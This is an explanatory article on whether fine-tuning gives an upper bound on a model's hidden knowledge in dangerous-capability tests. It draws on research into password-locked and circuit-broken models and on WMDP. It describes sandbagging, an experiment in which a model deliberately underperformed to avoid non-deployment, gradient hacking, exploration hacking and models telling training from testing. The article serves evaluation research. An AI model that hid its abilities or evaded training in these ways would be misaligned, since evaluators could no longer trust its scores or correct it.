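# Supervised fine-tuning as an upper bound on a model's knowledge in dangerous-capability assessments

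## Dangerous-capability tests and the place of fine-tuning in them

A dangerous-capability assessment is a set of tests meant to find out whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it unaided. Most of the tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than a hundred scientists and officials commented on, lists capabilities to assess, including cyberattack skills, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, psychological manipulation, and the ability to act without supervision. Developers test their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also run tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025.

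Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Testers use it in dangerous-capability assessments because a model may reveal less than it knows when they only ask it questions. After brief training on related questions with correct answers, the model often scores higher on questions it has not seen, and testers may be tempted to treat the higher score as an upper bound on what the model knew.

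### What depends on the score

Many leading developers have published policies that tie test results to action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. A threshold is a described level of ability, such as Anthropic's, in the version METR quotes, of being able to give significant help with such weapons to people who have only a basic technical background. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has promised to add safeguards against misuse and to protect the model more tightly against theft. If the safeguards are not ready, most of the policies call for holding back the release, and eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

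If a model's dangerous-capability score is too high, the developer may pay for unnecessary safeguards or lose some weeks, but if it is too low, the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Nobody can recall the model once the developer has released it for download. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that this kind of underestimate could lead to "catastrophic deployment decisions".

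Missing a dangerous capability is a more serious error than reporting one the model lacks, and it is easier to make. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that it can, but a failed attempt leaves open whether another would succeed. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as a lower bound on the worst possible, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

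A decision to release a model instead requires an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces such a bound and divides it into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer stand-in task, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the harm. Researchers call the third step elicitation, and it includes fine-tuning, careful prompting, and giving the model tools such as web search.

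### Weights, prompts and training examples

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to reduce the error. What the model learns about chemistry or the French Revolution ends up spread across the weights. Nobody can read a list of facts directly from them, so testers have to question the model to find out what it knows.

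In prompting, the tester writes an input and reads the model's output without changing its weights. How the tester writes the input can still change the score a good deal. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 37.7% of a set of exam questions correctly when the prompt contained only the question, and 43.9% when it also contained up to five solved examples.

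Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights. It needs demonstrations, each of them a question or task together with a good answer. For a multiple-choice test, the input half of a demonstration might look like this:

> Which planet in the solar system has the greatest mass?
> (A) Saturn
> (B) Neptune
> (C) Jupiter
> (D) Earth
> Answer:

The output half is the single letter C. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts the weights so that the probability of C goes up. The usual measure of error, or loss, for one demonstration with input x and desired output y is

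loss = −ln p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the desired output. A model that gives C a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92. At 0.9 the loss is down to 0.11. The training program works through all the demonstrations in this way, often several times over, and the tester then scores the model on different questions. That result is the fine-tuned score. The default score is what the model gets when testers simply prompt it, with no further training.

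The Jupiter question shows the model how the test is laid out, that a letter alone is enough, and that it should pick the correct option. These lessons apply to any other question in the same format. The demonstration also states a fact about Jupiter, which helps only where a test question touches on it. Testers therefore keep the training questions and the test questions apart, although something useful may still leak from one set to the other.

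METR describes two uses of fine-tuning in assessments. The first is to train a model not to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals do not lower its score. The second is to train it to perform better on the tested tasks, which the planet question illustrates.

### MMLU and WMDP

Research on this subject repeatedly uses two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, MMLU, is named after the title of the paper that introduced it and includes the exam questions on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had students collect its 15,908 questions from freely available sources, such as practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5% right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly by guesswork.

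Every question has four options, so a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. That floor matters when reading any score on such a test. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4

which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 45% then corresponds to knowing about 27% of the answers. The formula is crude, since a model that can rule out two options is no longer guessing blindly, but it shows why a score in the forties is less impressive than it sounds. It also shows that a score well below 25% is suspicious: to avoid the right answer so reliably, a model must have some idea which one it is.

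The 2020 paper contains an early hint that fine-tuning matters. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-weight model fine-tuned on other sets of questions, scored 48.9% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The models also differed in design and pretraining, so the comparison does not show how much of the lead came from fine-tuning.

The second benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, concerns hazards. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 3,668 four-option questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, reports that 1,273 of them concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The questions are a proxy because publishing a list of truly dangerous ones would itself be dangerous. They are meant to test knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is close to it or forms a component of it. Li, Pan and colleagues also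 filtered out sensitive and export-controlled material, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps that a weapon requires. They are more confident about low scores, which they take to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. That inference is sound only if the model's answers reflect what it knows.

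WMDP also measures unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. An unlearned model is meant to score low, but a low score alone cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach. Li and colleagues found that neither adversarial prompts nor simple read-outs of the network's internal activity recovered the knowledge their own method was meant to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues, however, point to a growing body of work in which unlearning techniques only hid the capability.

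Leading models now score close to the maximum on WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports scores of 91% in biology, 90% in chemistry and 91% in cybersecurity, measured before the company added safeguards. The human baselines were 61% in biology and 43% in chemistry, though xAI notes that these probably understate what specialists would score in their own fields. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds the same pattern across most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If a model scores 91% when simply asked, any knowledge it is hiding could raise its score only slightly. WMDP is more informative about weaker models, or models that someone has altered to score badly, and it remains available as the *WMDP* package in Inspect Evals, the UK government's open collection of tests.

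### Having a capability and showing it

Greenblatt and colleagues give informal definitions for describing a model that knows more than it shows, and say they know of no rigorous ones. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. The capability is hidden from a developer or outside auditor who does not know such a prompt, so an ability that the developer knows how to unlock may still be hidden from an auditor.

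Much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" prompt. Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because any correct translations must have come from the model. A prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because the model would score well by using translations the dictionary supplied. Fine-tuning raises the same worry, since a large enough training set of French words paired with English ones would amount to a dictionary.

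Under this definition, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may always exist. The definition also leaves out abilities that no reasonable prompt brings out but that light fine-tuning would. Such abilities matter a great deal once people can download a model, since they can fine-tune it as well. So it helps to have a term that does not depend on prompts. Stored knowledge is the facts the weights encode, whether or not the model states them when asked, and hidden knowledge is the part of it that the prompts known to the tester do not bring out.

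A model may answer below its knowledge for several reasons. The format may be unfamiliar, so that the model writes a paragraph where the grading program expects a letter. The model may also refuse, because developers train models to decline requests that look dangerous, and a refused question earns no marks. (Testers often avoid this by using a version without learned refusals, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree" or "helpful-only".) Finally, later training may have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. This can happen through unlearning, or in password-locked models, which researchers train to perform well only when the prompt contains a secret string.

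The remaining reason is sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms on a test of an ability it has. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, distinguish it from ordinary failure and from safety refusals, and trace it to two sources. A developer may instruct or train a model to underperform, usually for research (they include password-locked models here), or the behaviour may emerge from the aims the model has learned. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming in AI, describes an experiment that falls between the two. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the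 need to underperform. Nobody had told it to fail, but the researchers had told it explicitly what would happen if it did well. The result therefore shows that a model can act on such an incentive, but not how often models would do so in an ordinary test.

A tester usually does not know which of these causes is at work, or whether any of them is. For example, a model might score 45% by default on a four-option test of hazardous knowledge, then 70% on unseen questions after the tester fine-tunes it on a few hundred others from the same field. By the guessing formula, the share of answers it knows has risen from 27% to 60%. Some of the new correct answers may be recovered facts, which were already in the weights and became accessible through fine-tuning. Others may be taught facts, which fine-tuning added. If nearly all are recovered, the first test missed more than half of what the model knew.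 If many are taught, the 70% partly reflects knowledge the tester added. The tester has only the two scores from which to judge whether the second measures what the model knew before fine-tuning.

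## The argument that a fine-tuned score is an upper bound

When a model's score rises from 45% to 70% after fine-tuning, the tester needs a reason to treat 70% as the most the model could have known beforehand. Redwood Research's post on elicitation supplies most of that reason, as a set of claims about how the training questions relate to the test questions. With the usual complaint about prompting placed in front, the argument has five premises:

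1. A low score from prompting does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.
2. A model that underperforms on the test questions also underperforms on the training questions.
3. Underperforming on the training questions raises the loss.
4. Where underperforming raises the loss, training removes it.
5. Underperformance that disappears on the training questions also disappears on the test questions.

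If all five premises hold, the fine-tuned model answers the test questions at least as well as its stored knowledge allows, so its score is an upper bound on what it could have scored from that knowledge alone. The premises don't imply that the bound is close. For example, a model that learned new facts during fine-tuning would satisfy all of them.

Underperformance here means any behavior that keeps a score below what the model's knowledge would allow, including refusals and trouble with the format. The post focuses on sandbagging because a developer who can rule it out should be able to rule out the milder behaviors with similar arguments.

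### Prompting can find knowledge but cannot rule it out

*The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imaginary model that recognises test questions and answers them using a weaker component inside itself, but uses its full ability on everything else. A tester could ask every question in the test and see only weak answers. Rewording the questions might not reveal the model's full ability either. In principle, a model could give weak answers until the prompt contained the two prime factors of some enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester could work them out.

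*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors white-box access, which includes the weights and the ability to fine-tune. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, and no finite number of queries can rule out a failure without further assumptions about the model. A developer who knows the test questions could even change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. As of January 2024, outside audits of the leading models had, as far as was publicly known, relied mainly on black-box access.

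An experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also supports the argument. One team built five models, training some to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those. Without training the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly in 160 person-hours. One underperformer, called Cedar, imitated a weaker model so well that neither careful prompting nor close reading of its answers exposed it, but fine-tuning brought out its ability.

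An easier approach would be to prompt a helpful-only model, one without learned refusals, and argue that it has no other reason to hold back. Redwood Research explains when that would work. Helpfulness training removes habits that show up during the training. The developer can easily target an aversion to harmful tasks by including some dangerous requests and correcting the responses, but a habit confined to a few strategically important tasks may never come up. Redwood considered such targeted sandbagging beyond the models available at the time. That assumption now looks weaker, because Taylor and colleagues cite work showing that leading models can behave differently under evaluation and adjust their performance to match weaker systems. When they trained their own underperforming models to stop refusing, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down.

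### What training does to a withheld answer

Suppose that the answer to a four-option question is C and that the model, for whatever reason, gives C a probability of only 0.05. The loss, −ln 0.05, is then 3.0. To produce its probabilities the model first computes a raw score for each option, and the rate at which the loss changes with the raw score of C is

p(C) − 1

This is −0.95 at a probability of 0.05, a strong push upward, but only −0.05 at a probability of 0.95. So a model that confidently gives wrong answers receives about the largest possible correction, whether or not it has the knowledge to answer correctly. The premise that underperformance raises the loss therefore holds almost automatically on a multiple-choice test, provided the answer key is right.

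It is less certain whether training then removes the habit. Training can lower the loss on a withheld answer by weakening whatever makes the model withhold answers, or by storing the right answer to each training question separately. Weakening the habit helps on every training question, so the small adjustments from all of them add up, while storing an answer helps only with that question. This is some reason to expect training to remove the habit first. Redwood Research reasons similarly that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and that a few examples are enough to remove refusals.

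*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) puts the same contrast into simple mathematical models. In one, a learner already has m candidate rules for a task but does not know which applies. Its uncertainty is log₂ m bits, or 4 bits for 16 rules, and a single example that fits only one rule removes all of it. The paper illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. A model that can give any of these needs only one demonstration to know which kind the tester wants.

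In another of their models the learner has to pick up n separate concepts and meets them at random, one per example. The expected number of examples before it has met all of them is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which for 100 concepts comes to about 519. Recovering withheld knowledge resembles choosing among rules, and teaching a body of facts resembles collecting the concepts. The teacher's position is worse still when the facts are independent, meaning that learning some gives no help in guessing the others, because the tester keeps the test questions out of the training set. In that case fine-tuning can improve the score on unseen questions only through something general, such as the format or the lifting of a habit. These are deliberately simple models, and Donoway and colleagues present them as illustrations of learning, one effect at a time.

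A capable enough model might also interfere with the training. Redwood Research discusses a scenario from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, known as gradient hacking, in which the model checks whether its goals are intact and fails badly if they are not. Any small change to those goals would then raise the loss, so training would avoid it. The model would need unusual insight into how changes to its own weights affect it, and it is unclear whether this would work at all. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures, such as having too few demonstrations, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

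### Whether the training questions share the habit

Training can correct only behavior that appears on the training questions. The standard way to make those questions representative is to split a large pool at random. If a share q of the pool triggers underperformance, the chance that none of n training questions triggers it is about (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 5% and 100 training questions, that chance is 0.6%. Underperformance too rare to appear in the training questions would also have little effect on the final score, because a model that withholds 1% of its answers loses about one point.

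The calculation fails when the pool of tasks is small. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, one of which is colluding with other AI systems, split evenly into training and test sets. If the model sandbags only on collusion, there is a 50% chance that collusion lands in the test set and the model is never trained on it. Random splitting gives a guarantee only over many draws, so the post advises developers to ask directly whether the model would plausibly sandbag on the training tasks they have.

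Testers may also keep the training and test sets apart on purpose. For example, they may want to know whether a model would misbehave on seeing a particular date. If they train it on exactly that task, it will learn to do so, as even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, probably would. Making the training tasks less like the test reduces this teaching, but it also makes it more likely that a habit is present only in the test.

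The remaining step, from the training questions to the test questions, depends on how the model implements the habit. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) offers encouraging evidence from a technique that leaves the weights alone and resets a few values in the network's internal activity to their values in an honest model. Across eleven password-locked models, it closed 94% to 101% of the gap between withheld and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. A correction worked out on grade-school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that the models withheld on WMDP. The correction depended on how the researchers had induced the underperformance and hardly at all on the subject, as the argument requires. However, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs a grader marks as good)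 each induced underperformance that needed a different correction, so a model that held back for two reasons might need training against both.

Taylor and colleagues built a model, Oak, that underperformed on a single cybersecurity test. Training Oak on other tests hardly changed its score on that one, which contradicts the argument's premise. The argument is therefore safest when the training questions come from the same pool as the test questions.

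### What the bound has to cover

Redwood Research distinguishes two things a developer may want to bound. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. For example, a model might hold back during testing and stop holding back once people rely on it. For either purpose, the developer uses a stand-in, called a "bounding adversary", that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

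In tests for misuse by people, a team of testers usually stands in for the adversary, and whether the team is good enough depends on how its labour and skill compare with the adversary's. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and be more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. The contractors can also adopt better methods as outsiders publish them. But once anyone can download the weights, the developer faces roughly the entire machine-learning research community, and no developer can hire a team to match that. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can rerun the tests as methods improve and restrict the model when a result looks bad. After the weights are published, it can still rerun the tests but can no longer restrict the model.

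When the worry is the model's own behaviour, the developer wants to know what the model would do if it stopped holding back, and uses the fine-tuned version as a stand-in. Counting contractors does not help here, and the premises about shared habits matter most for this use. A tester who only wants to match a human adversary can simply ask whether the testers trained the model at least as well as the adversary could.

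### Default answers, stored knowledge and what a model could learn

The word "knows" can refer to three different quantities here. Let d be the default score, k the score the model would get if it answered with everything it has stored, and t(c) the score it could reach after someone spent an amount c on training it, counted in examples, computing time or money. Leaving luck aside, and for any budget large enough to clear away the underperformance,

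d ≤ k ≤ t(c)

and a bigger budget, well used, makes t(c) larger. The fine-tuned score f is what the tester managed to reach with one particular budget and method. It bounds stored knowledge if f ≥ k, and it bounds an adversary with budget c if f ≥ t(c). These are different requirements, and a score can meet the first and miss the second.

In the earlier example, the model scored 70% after fine-tuning. If its stored knowledge alone would produce a score of 65%, then 70% is a correct upper bound on that knowledge, though five points too high. If someone with the weights and a modest budget could get the model to 80%, then 70% is not an upper bound on what that person could achieve. If stored knowledge alone would produce 75%, the fine-tuning failed to bring some of it out, and 70% is not an upper bound on either that knowledge or what such a person could achieve.

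Underestimating the model's knowledge is the dangerous error. An overestimate only makes the bound loose, and how much that matters depends on the developer's threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a fine-tuned score of 70% shows that the model's stored knowledge is below it, even if half the gain came from facts taught during fine-tuning. If the threshold is 60%, the developer has to find out how much of the gain came from knowledge the model already had.

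Fine-tuning can easily produce a loose upper bound. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning can do more than elicit existing ability, since good enough demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, the researchers knew the password for each underperforming model, which gave them an independent estimate of what it was withholding. Fine-tuning always raised Cedar's score above its score with the password. On the one test where Oak underperformed, fine-tuning added about 35 points and the password only 13. Some of the excess may have been ability that the models already had but the password did not bring out. The tic-tac-toe test is clearer evidence, because the computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every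 game by repeating the moves in its one demonstration. Most of the models rose to nearly 100%, which is a valid upper bound on their skill at the game but doesn't show how well they could play before fine-tuning.

### The saturation objection

If teaching a model can raise the bound, enough teaching could raise it to the top of the scale. Suppose a tester trains a model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of virology papers. Its score on a virology test would probably rise a great deal. This might happen even if pretraining had included the same papers, because the model would now have trained on them most recently. Much the same would hold for other capable models and other tests of fact. A method that gives every model an upper bound near 100% does not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

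The reply is that the right amount of training depends on who the developer assumes will hold the weights. If the model runs on the developer's servers and customers can only send it prompts, none of them can train it on a billion tokens of virology. The tester then needs an upper bound on what the model already knows, and should train it just enough to stop the underperformance. If the developer also sells fine-tuning as a service, the bound has to include what the model could learn from any data customers could get past the developer's checks. If thieves take the weights or the developer publishes them, whoever holds them can train on anything they can collect, and we should expect them to, so heavy training is a fair imitation of the threat. Casper and colleagues give a real example of each way a developer can lose control over further training: Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose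 weights leaked; Llama 2, which Meta released openly; and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

This answers the objection, but it means that a fine-tuned score is hard to interpret without knowing how much training data was used. A score of 70% means something very different after 300 questions than after a billion tokens. Donoway and colleagues explain why the difference matters for safety. People with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas teaching it a missing one takes more information, and the size of that obstacle is easier to predict. Someone who has collected a billion tokens of virology papers already has the information in them, though the model may make it easier to use. The tester therefore cannot ignore the result, but it is weak evidence about what the model contained before fine-tuning.

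### Short answers and long tasks

The argument works best for questions with short answers that a tester can check. On a multiple-choice test, the demonstration is a single letter, experts can confirm it in advance, and no model can improve on a correct answer. None of this holds for an agentic task, in which a model works through many steps on its own, such as writing code, running it and trying again if it fails.

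First, the demonstrator may be worse at the task than the model. Training then rewards the model for imitating a weaker performance, and the loss no longer penalizes underperformance. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from a weaker model, the models often scored well below what they achieved with the password. They conclude that the same problem weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Taylor and colleagues doubt that testers can always produce first-rate demonstrations for open-ended work such as research.

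Even an expert's demonstration may be a poor one for a model to copy. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, according to Redwood Research. A model trained to work at a human's pace might do worse than it would using its own methods. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to learn to give the correct letter.

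Long outputs also give a model a way to tell training from testing. During supervised fine-tuning it predicts the next token of text somebody else wrote, and during the test it continues its own text. Models can often recognise the difference because they have computed how likely they were to write each word. A scheming model could therefore imitate the demonstrations faithfully in training and still underperform in the test. The post suggests splicing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that it cannot predict whose words come next. A one-letter answer avoids the problem because there is no earlier output to recognise, unless the model reasons at length before choosing the letter. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations written by another model may disrupt the model's way of reasoning.

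Testers who cannot demonstrate a task but can recognise success may turn to reinforcement learning, which lets the model find its own methods. They then lose an advantage of supervised fine-tuning, which is choosing the answers the model trains on. The model generates the attempts instead, and if it never tries the approach that would succeed, there is nothing to reward. When a model strategically avoids successful approaches, researchers call this exploration hacking.

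The two kinds of test also differ in how much rare sandbagging matters. Withholding one answer in a hundred barely changes the average score on a knowledge test. But if success at any one of a hundred tasks would be dangerous, the one task on which the model still sandbags could be the one that makes it dangerous. Training might not remove that sandbagging, because it would add so little to the average loss.

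Even a valid upper bound on a model's knowledge does not bound everything that people could do with the model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this kind of fine-tuning does not estimate how much a model gains from tools, or from software that lets it act as an agent. Testers have to measure that gain separately, because a model that lacks a fact may be able to look it up.

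## How few examples bring hidden knowledge out

Testers can't easily learn how many demonstrations they need by experimenting on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how much knowledge the model has stored. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that only a few natural cases of hidden ability are known, such as models that gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. The researchers therefore hid abilities on purpose, in a way they could reverse, and measured how much training it took to recover them.

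### Locking a model and unlocking it

To make a password-locked model, researchers start with an ordinary capable model and collect good and bad answers to a task. The good answers usually come from a copy of the model fine-tuned to do the task as well as it can. The bad answers come from a much weaker model. Because this model often makes no real attempt at the task, the researchers train it to imitate the good answers, and it then produces answers that look right but are frequently wrong.

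Next they train a fresh copy of the capable model to give the good answer when the password appears at both the beginning and end of the prompt, and the bad answer otherwise. Greenblatt and colleagues used the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the bad examples they inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game, so that the model would respond to the correct password rather than to any odd sentence.

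To test an elicitation method, the researchers behave as if they had never heard of the password. They fine-tune the locked model on new problems with good answers, then score it on problems it has not seen. If d is the default score, p the score with the password and f the fine-tuned score, the share of the hidden performance that fine-tuning recovered is

(f − d)/(p − d)

If a model scores 30% by default, 60% with the password and 57% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered 27 of the 30 hidden percentage points, or 90%. The password contains no information about the problems, so whatever the model can do with it must already be in the weights. A natural model has no password, so the tester has only the default and fine-tuned scores and can't calculate the share recovered.

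The measurement would be worthless if the model had been trained on the same problems during locking, since it would already have seen their correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore split each set of problems into four parts, using 10% to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for the final test.

### One demonstration or several hundred

This experiment used models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks. The weak models came from an older family called Pythia, and most had 1 billion weights.

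| Task | Problems | What the model writes | Source of the demonstrations | Demonstrations that recovered most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | A program | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | A worked solution | GPT-4 | Often one |
| Criticism of code | 3,726 | An explanation of the error in a program | Critiques written by GPT-4 | Very few, but the score levelled off below the password score |
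| MMLU | 15,439 | One letter | The answer key | A few hundred |

On the three tasks with long answers, the score jumped after one or a few demonstrations and then barely rose. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on 4. In programming and mathematics, the score levelled off close to the password score. In code criticism a large gap remained, probably because the researchers had used reinforcement learning to make the hidden critiques better than the GPT-4 critiques they used as demonstrations. The gap nearly closed when they trained on the hidden model's own critiques instead.

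The MMLU curve climbs much more slowly, though it also ends near the password score. On MMLU, solved examples in the prompt could not replace training, because the researchers had included a correctly answered question in the locking prompts and the model had learned to give bad answers despite it.

When there was only one demonstration, the researchers trained the model on it 256 to 1,024 times. With 128 demonstrations, they made 2 to 8 passes, so the total number of examples was the same. The curves therefore show the value of more distinct demonstrations, with the amount of training held roughly constant. For each point, the researchers also kept whichever number of passes gave the best average test score, which inflates the results a little.

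### Why a multiple-choice test takes more

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. To illustrate with invented numbers how much the extra information could matter, suppose that the locked model can answer either by using its real ability or by imitating the weak model, and that training has to favour the real ability. On a multiple-choice question, the real ability gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 and the imitation gives it 0.3, so one demonstration favours the real ability by 2 to 1.

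Now take a worked solution of 200 tokens, and suppose that the real ability gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 while the imitation gives it 0.7. The two hardly differ on any one token, but over the whole solution the odds are

(0.8/0.7)²⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹¹

in favour of the real ability. It would take about 39 multiple-choice answers to produce odds that long. Fine-tuning doesn't literally weigh up two hypotheses, but each token in a demonstration adds its own push to the weights, so a long solution pushes many times where a letter pushes once.

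A model that trains on one question with the answer C can bring its loss close to zero by answering C to that question or to every question, and neither helps on the test. There is no equally easy shortcut when the model trains on a 200-token program.

The format of the questions may not account for the whole difference, because the learning rate also differed. This rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was a tenth as large in the MMLU runs as on the other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues used the same low rate to lock the model, so the comparison is not obviously unfair.

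The MMLU figure is the relevant one for tests of hazardous knowledge, because these are often multiple-choice. A tester who trains a model on four questions and sees no improvement has learned very little. Needing a few hundred questions is also awkward when the test is small. The chemistry part of WMDP has 408 questions. If 300 go into training, 108 are left, and a score of 70% on 108 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The biology part has 1,273 questions, so the same split would leave 973 for testing.

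### Models locked from the start of training

All of these models learned their abilities in pretraining and were locked afterwards. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes that are easy to undo, so the locks may have opened easily because they were superficial too. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models that had never been unlocked, but they had the resources to train such models only on a very small scale.

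The researchers used models with 18 million weights and an artificial task built from 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four other digits. A prompt names two functions and gives a starting number. The model has to write down the result of the first function, then the result of applying the second function to that. In the "weak" version of the task, 16 of the 32 functions return the digits unchanged. The researchers locked some models in the usual way, by training them on correct answers first and adding the lock later. They trained others on the mixture of passwords, good answers and weak answers from the start.

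The models locked from the start needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent as those locked by fine-tuning. They all unlocked eventually, still with a small number of demonstrations. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those locked with more data were harder to unlock.

This supports the general finding more than the exact numbers. If a factor of 2 to 4 also applied to MMLU, "a few hundred" could become a thousand or more, which would exceed WMDP's entire chemistry section. That is a long extrapolation from toy models working on digits, but the toy result does show that the number of examples needed depends partly on how the model was locked. In the MMLU experiment, locking used about 6,200 questions, with eight passes over them, and unlocking took perhaps a twentieth as many.

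### A lock designed to be harder to open

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of unlocking password-locked models that the researchers had tried to make harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking. Ordinary password-locking trains only the model's outputs. Circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to be different when the password is missing, which disrupts the useful intermediate steps well before the model produces an answer.

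Hofstätter and colleagues tested prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning. Steering changes the model's internal activity as it runs, typically by adding a fixed pattern, without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. Combining techniques seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

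The multiple-choice results do not show that fine-tuning was necessary, since a good prompt would have been enough. The programming result is better evidence that fine-tuning was needed, because simpler methods had failed on that task.

Later researchers retested the released models, and their scores make the ranking less clear. Niyigaba and colleagues tested versions built on two Mistral models, one that had only been pretrained ("base") and one trained to follow instructions ("instruct"). The fine-tuning scores are averages over five runs.

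| Released model | Five solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning of all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 58% | 28% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51% | 18% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 27% | 58% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28% | 29% |

Fine-tuning did much worse than a prompt on the ordinary locks, but much better on one of the two circuit-broken models. A tester relying on either method alone would have badly underestimated at least one of these models. The fine-tuning scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points on the password-locked base model, so unstable training, rather than an inability to remove the lock, may explain part of the poor performance.

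*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports a worse result for fine-tuning. The researchers built a circuit-broken model from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of its hidden performance. With the password, the model scored within 4 points of the original, so the knowledge was still there. The paper also qualifies the verdict on steering. On the released password-locked Mistral models, setting the internal values to those of an honest model, instead of adding a pattern to them, recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance.

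### Larger models

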